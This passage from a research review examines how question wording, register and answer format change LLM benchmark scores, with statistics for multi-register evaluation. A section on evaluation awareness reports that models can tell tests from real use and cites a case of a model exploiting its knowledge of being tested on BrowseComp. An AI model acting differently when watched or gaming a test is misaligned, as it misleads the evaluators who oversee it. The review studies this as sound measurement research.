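When users asked the questions, GPT-4o's accuracy in mathematics and physics was 7 to 21 points lower than its free-reply score, while Llama's hardly fell. Users add ambiguity, but they also catch some mistakes, and Llama made more mistakes to catch. On moral scenarios, people in the Llama group who answered without help scored 79%, compared with 49% for Llama alone. The answer format also had a large effect. In high school mathematics, GPT-4o scored 36 points higher when it could write out a reply, more than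 twice the drop when users asked the questions.

To find out where the losses came from, Chang and colleagues looked at questions that a model alone had answered correctly in all 50 attempts but that users got wrong. There were over 300 such conversations with GPT-4o:

- In 36%, GPT-4o gave the correct answer, but the user chose another one.
- In 43%, it gave no clear answer.
- In 21%, it gave a wrong answer.

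In about two thirds of these failures, the user never received the correct answer. In 69% of them, the user's first real message was not a close rewording of the test question. It was often a related question that left out something essential, such as a number in a mathematics problem. This suggests that changes in content did more damage than changes in style. But many successful conversations may have begun just as loosely, so the 69% alone doesn't show that loose wording caused the failures.

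### Medical scenarios

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a larger trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read a scenario, such as a student's sudden severe headache, then named the conditions it might involve and chose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever source they normally would.

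The models did much better alone than when people used them. When the researchers gave the models the full scenario, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People who used the same models did so less than 34.5% and 44.2% of the time, respectively. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people with models and named a relevant condition more often.

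In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, or about 69% on average. About 26 points of the drop from 94.9% therefore occurred because the model did not name a relevant condition, and at least 34 points because participants left a condition that had come up out of their answers. The choice was hard for participants because the models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation and only 34% of the suggestions were correct.

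Users' omissions explain at least part of the first loss. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that users gave incomplete information at the start of 16. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later, but in the other nine the gaps remained.

Wording may have contributed too. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The small differences in wording could have caused the different advice, but so could chance, since a model can give different replies to the same message. Sending each message many times would distinguish these explanations.

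Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their scores on the ten scenarios did not predict the human scores. Chang and colleagues found that simulated users made too few human mistakes until they trained the simulator on real conversations. Language models also wrote most of the casual rewordings in the experiments described earlier, so those rewordings probably leave out less information than real users do.

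## What the evidence means for evaluating models

Most benchmarks ask each question in one wording. The score estimates how often a model would answer similar questions correctly with the same style of wording, layout and grading rules. It doesn't show how much accuracy would change if people worded the questions differently, and its margin of error usually leaves out this variation too.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of questions they represent. The same distinction applies to how questions are worded. A model's accuracy on exam items may be exactly what a testing company needs to know, but it is only indirect evidence of how accurately a chatbot answers users who write casually.

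### How far one wording can mislead

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives a formula that treats both questions and wordings as samples from larger populations. A simplified version is:

squared error of the score = question variance ÷ N + wording variance ÷ V + interaction variance ÷ (N × V)

Here, N is the number of questions and V is the number of wordings. The interaction is large when a wording helps with some questions and hurts with others. The second term doesn't contain N, so adding questions can't reduce the error that comes from using only one wording.

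Suppose a model gets 80% of 500 questions right. The usual standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 500), or 1.8 percentage points. If the model's accuracy also varies between registers with a standard deviation of 4 points, the score from one register has a standard error of √(1.8² + 4²), or 4.4 points, as an estimate of average accuracy across registers. The 95% margin of error rises from 3.5 points to about 8.6. Averaging scores from eight registers reduces the standard error to √(1.8² + 4² ÷ 8), or about 2.3 points.

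| Design | Answers needed | Error from questions | Error from registers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 questions, one register | 500 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 10,000 questions, one register | 10,000 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 500 questions, all eight registers | 4,000 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 500 questions, each in one of eight registers | 500 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 2.3 |

The last row shows that an evaluator can get most of the benefit without extra model calls by assigning each question to a register at random. This design gives a better estimate of average accuracy, but it can't show which register lowers accuracy, because each register's score rests on about 62 questions and has a standard error of 5 points.

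These figures assume that the questions and registers are independent random draws from the populations we care about, and that a register shifts accuracy by about the same amount on every question. If the shift varies from question to question, asking every question in all eight registers also averages out part of the 1.8 points, and the third design does slightly better than the fourth.

The 4-point standard deviation is also an assumption. In Messing's test on MMLU, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompt wordings, which suggests a standard deviation of roughly 0.7 points. With that value, using one wording would give a total error of 1.9 points, hardly more than the usual figure. But those prompts varied only the instructions, not the question. A value of 4 points is probably too high for strong models and questions that contain all the necessary information, because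 informal wording mattered little in the experiments without search. It may be too low for small models.

### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to use several prompts for every question. Karmakar and Chatterjee cite an early argument for this, *State of What Art? A Call for Multi-Prompt LLM Evaluation* (Mizrahi et al., 2024). Some benchmarks now do this. *FIN-bench-v2* (2025), a set of tests for Finnish, has five prompts for each task in each of two formats. On many tasks the five prompts gave similar scores, but on one multiple-choice reading test the average score over all models ranged from about 0.37 to 0.57 depending on the prompt. Like most current evaluations, *FIN-bench-v2* varies the template around the question but not the register of the question itself.

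Varying the register takes more work, mainly because someone has to check the rewrites. Eight versions of 500 questions make 4,000 texts. If people rejected 7% of them, the rate for the formal rewrites that Chataigner and colleagues checked, about 280 would need fixing.

Messing recommends running a small pilot to find out where the variation comes from before paying for more prompts. On MMLU, all the terms involving the prompt made up 2.7% of the variance and differences between questions made up about 80%, so a limited budget was best spent on adding questions first. Once the pool of 200 questions ran out, averaging over prompts cut the remaining error roughly in half. Asking the same question three times in the same wording produced 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of the best design at the same cost. A safety benchmark needed a different remedy, because the choice of grading model accounted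 for 44% of the variance and the prompt wording for less than 0.5%.

An average over registers can hide one in which the model does badly, so it makes sense to report the worst register too. Karmakar and Chatterjee similarly recommend reporting the gap between the best and worst prompts alongside accuracy, in a checklist that also covers confidence. The gap on one test is a poor guide to the gap on another. For Mistral-7B, the gap was 50 points on classifying sentences as positive or negative, but 1.4 points on MMLU-Pro.

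However, the lowest of several scores is biased downwards. If a model were equally accurate in eight registers, with an independent random error of 1.8 points in each score, the lowest score would average about 2.5 points below the true figure. An evaluator can avoid this bias by using half the questions to find the worst register and the other half to measure accuracy in it, though this widens the margin of error. Someone should also read a sample of the replies in that register, because strict grading can make correct answers look wrong, as Hua and colleagues showed.

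For a product with known users, the most relevant average weights each register by its share of real use. Suppose 70% of questions are casual chat, where the model scores 76%, 20% are exam items (84%), and 10% are academic queries (82%). The weighted accuracy is 78.2%, compared with 80.7% if all three count equally. If these registers cover everything users write, the differences between them don't count as sampling error, because the evaluator has measured all of them.

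The weights are hard to find. Companies have chat logs, but outside researchers usually rely on public collections. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) needed samples of ordinary use for their benchmark, *EvalDetectBench*, and they concede that these samples probably don't match any provider's real traffic. Weights also can't make up for information that users leave out, as some did in the study by Chang and colleagues.

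### Comparing scores question by question

Evaluators can get a more precise comparison from the answers they already have by pairing them by question. Suppose a model gets 80% of 500 questions right in formal wording and 77% in casual wording. If we treat these as two unrelated tests, the 3-point difference has a standard error of 2.6 points. But if the model got 30 questions right only in the formal wording and 15 right only in the casual one, we can base a paired comparison on those 45 questions, because the rest don't distinguish the two wordings. The standard error is then 1.3 points. The same method can compare two models on the same wording.

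Pairing requires only keeping the results for each question, and Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends it for comparing models. The paper also gives formulas for clustered answers, which matter when a test contains several versions of each question. Eight versions of 500 questions give 4,000 answers, and treating these as independent gives a standard error of 0.6 points. If the model's verdict is the same in all eight versions of a question, the correct figure is still 1.8. The usual solution, which *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) applies to paraphrases, is to resample whole questions with all their versions attached. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, does the paired and clustered calculations automatically, but none of these methods account for registers that the test left out.

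### When one wording is enough

Testing a model with a single wording is defensible when the product always uses that wording, for example when a program inserts a drug's name into the same template every time. It is also a reasonable way to check whether a new version of a model has become worse at a familiar task, as long as the developer doesn't present the score as the model's general accuracy.

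Comparing models with a single prompt wording can be misleading, because the same wording may help or hurt some models more than others. Among small models tested on ARC-Challenge, the gap between the best and worst of four prompts was about 5 points for Phi-4-mini and 37 for Gemma-3-4B, so the choice of prompt could decide which of the two looks better. Training may reduce the problem, as it did when Liu and colleagues trained a model on several formats. But if developers train on the wordings in a public test, the test no longer shows how well the model handles unfamiliar ones.

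### Answers that differ in style

Rewording the questions won't help if the style of the answers reveals which one is true. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in the current two-option version of TruthfulQA. The benchmark's creators released that version in 2025, after other researchers showed that simple test-taking tricks worked on the original multiple-choice version.

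Namjoo and colleagues took the 790 pairs of true and false answers and measured six surface features of each answer:

- whether it begins with a negation
- how many negations it contains
- how much it hedges
- how many words it has
- how long the words are
- how varied the words are

A simple classifier that used only these features, and never saw the question, correctly labelled 68.9% of the answers as true or false, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the improvement over guessing came from negation. The word "no" appears in 195 true answers and 49 false ones, and "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones. Without the two negation features, accuracy fell to 58.2%.

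Joshi and colleagues checked for the same shortcut, a preference for "no," in their own experiment, although Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that negation is sometimes appropriate. Of the thirteen other benchmarks in their audit, HaluEval QA leaked the most, with false answers averaging 11.2 words and true ones 2.3.

Models don't necessarily use a cue just because it exists. The researchers removed the pairs that contributed most to the leak, and the classifier got only 52.2% of the remaining 476 right. Fourteen open models ranked similarly on these pairs and on the full set (a correlation of 0.915, compared with an average of 0.961 for random subsets of the same size). So the cues probably have little effect on which of these models looks best, though they may raise all the scores.

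The cues had a clearer effect on classifiers trained on models' internal representations, which work much like truth probes. Namjoo and colleagues tested the classifiers on 131 new pairs in which the false answer was longer and hedged and began with a negation, while the true answer was a short positive statement. A classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B got 27% right after training on the full TruthfulQA and 45% after training on the cleaned version. The improvement was statistically significant for five of nine models. Cleaning made no significant difference for any model on another 131 pairs written without regard to these cues. A truth probe trained on TruthfulQA may therefore have learned partly to detect negation.

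A drawback of the cleaned set for studying genre is that it keeps only 6 of 22 pairs about superstitions and 3 of 16 about nutrition, topics where folklore and reference works often disagree. New questions about misconceptions would be better for this purpose, with "yes" as the correct answer to half of them. For example, the correct answer to "Can bats see?" is "yes", but many people think bats are blind.

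### Does recognising a test change factual answers?

A model might answer an exam question differently because the question looks like a test. A model's ability to detect that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness. It can explain differences in accuracy between genres only if the wording affects whether the model detects a test, and if detecting one changes its factual answers.

Models can often recognise tests when asked to. Li and colleagues showed 12 models transcripts from both tests and ordinary use. The models' AUROC for telling the two apart ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Noticing a test without being asked may be harder.

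Much of a model's ability to tell tests from ordinary use seems to depend on layout. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a classifier on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B to separate benchmark questions from chat messages. When a language model rewrote real users' messages as benchmark items, the classifier labelled 94.5% of them as tests. When the rewrites had an academic tone but no benchmark layout, the classifier labelled almost none as tests.

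In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured how well 37 open models recognise tests. On ordinary transcripts, 24 did better than chance, and the best had an AUROC of 0.714. On Devbunova's prompts, which include tests and real requests in each of two layouts, the best AUROC was 0.622, and Gemma-2-9B's fell from 0.676 to 0.508, about chance.

There is also evidence that a prompt's style affects whether models judge that they are being tested. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write paragraphs in the style of AI researchers and of ordinary users, then asked several models whether they were in a test. Researcher-style text raised the models' estimated probability of a test by 13 to 27 percentage points, even when the system prompt stated that the model was talking to real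 users.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with Devbunova's result. Her classifier had learned to detect layout, so it could miss a response to tone. The researcher-style paragraphs also contained citations and technical detail, and the two printed examples are about different subjects (cryptographic keys and social media posts). Rewording one short question in an academic style might have a much smaller effect.

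Models' replies rarely show signs of test awareness. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026), a probe could separate test prompts from real ones in all six open models, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies contained no sign of awareness, and the probe's score poorly predicted which replies contained one. An evaluator therefore can't rule out an effect of test awareness just because the replies don't mention a test.

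None of these five studies measured whether recognising a test changes factual accuracy. Heidari and colleagues used TruthfulQA questions as examples of test prompts but didn't score the answers. Nayan and colleagues measured compliance with harmful requests. Average compliance fell from 18.0% to 13.2% when the prompt mentioned a grader, and to 12.2% when the prompt described the situation as real, so recognising a test can't fully explain the drop.

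Li and colleagues also cite an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6 as an example of models exploiting the knowledge that they are being tested. The test was BrowseComp, in which a model searches the web for answers. Such cheating could raise a factual score, but it is different from an exam-like question making a model recall facts more accurately.

### The missing experiment

The experiments described so far each vary part of what matters. A fuller test would put the same questions in forum, exam, academic and chat wordings, use both common misconceptions and plain facts, and compare base models with the assistants built from them. For the question about bats, the four versions might be:

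- Forum: "ok random question but can bats see or not lol"
- Exam: "State whether bats are able to see."
- Academic: "Do bats possess the capacity for vision?"
- Chat: "can bats see"

None of the four versions gives the asker's opinion or adds a detail. All of them require a short free-text answer, so format doesn't vary with genre. A smaller second experiment could add answer options to all four. Each question needs several rewrites in each genre, so that one odd sentence isn't mistaken for an effect of genre. People should check that every rewrite keeps the meaning.

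Each version also needs a short frame for the base model, such as a thread title or an exam heading, and the assistant should get the same frames. The plain facts should be about as hard as the misconceptions, as measured in a separate pilot with other wordings. Graders should not see which wording produced each reply. They should judge replies by meaning and sort them into correct answers, the popular misconception, other errors, and refusals to answer.

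The main result would be a difference between two gaps. If accuracy is 12 points lower in forum wording than in academic wording for misconceptions, and 2 points lower for plain facts, the difference is 10 points. The rival explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Gap between wordings | Base model or assistant | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of sources | Much larger for misconceptions, with the popular myth as the usual error | Larger in the base model | Showing that a reference librarian is replying to the forum post closes the gap |
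| Missing information | Only where a rewrite lost a detail, for both kinds of question | Similar, except that the assistant may ask for clarification | Restoring the detail in the same style closes the gap |
| Unfamiliar wording | Similar for both kinds of question | Larger in whichever has seen less text in that style | Within a genre, more predictable rewrites get better answers |
| Inference about the asker | More simplified, agreeable or declined replies in some wordings | Probably larger in the assistant | Giving the same description of the asker in every wording closes the gap |
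| Measurement artefact | Either kind of question, mainly under strict grading | Larger in whichever follows the requested form less well | Careful grading by hand closes the gap |
| Recognising a test | Exam wording differs from the other three, perhaps with more guesses | Probably larger in the assistant | Telling the model that the chat question is part of a test has the same effect |

More than one explanation may be right, and the pattern could differ between models. The mixture account would be hard to defend if a base model gave popular myths equally often in all four wordings, as long as the frames made the genres recognisable. Finding no gap in the assistant alone would be weaker evidence against it, since post-training may put nearly all the weight on one source.

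The experiment would have to be large to detect small effects. Suppose a quarter of the questions get different verdicts in forum and academic wording. With 500 questions of each kind, the difference between the two gaps would have a standard error of about 3.2 points. The true difference would have to be about 9 points for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% level. That may be enough for base models, which could show large effects under the mixture account. Detecting a gap of only 2 points, as in the theory section's example after post-training, would take nearly 10,000 questions of each kind.

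Evaluators would need fewer questions if they sampled several answers to each prompt or recorded the probability that the model gives to the true answer and to the popular myth.
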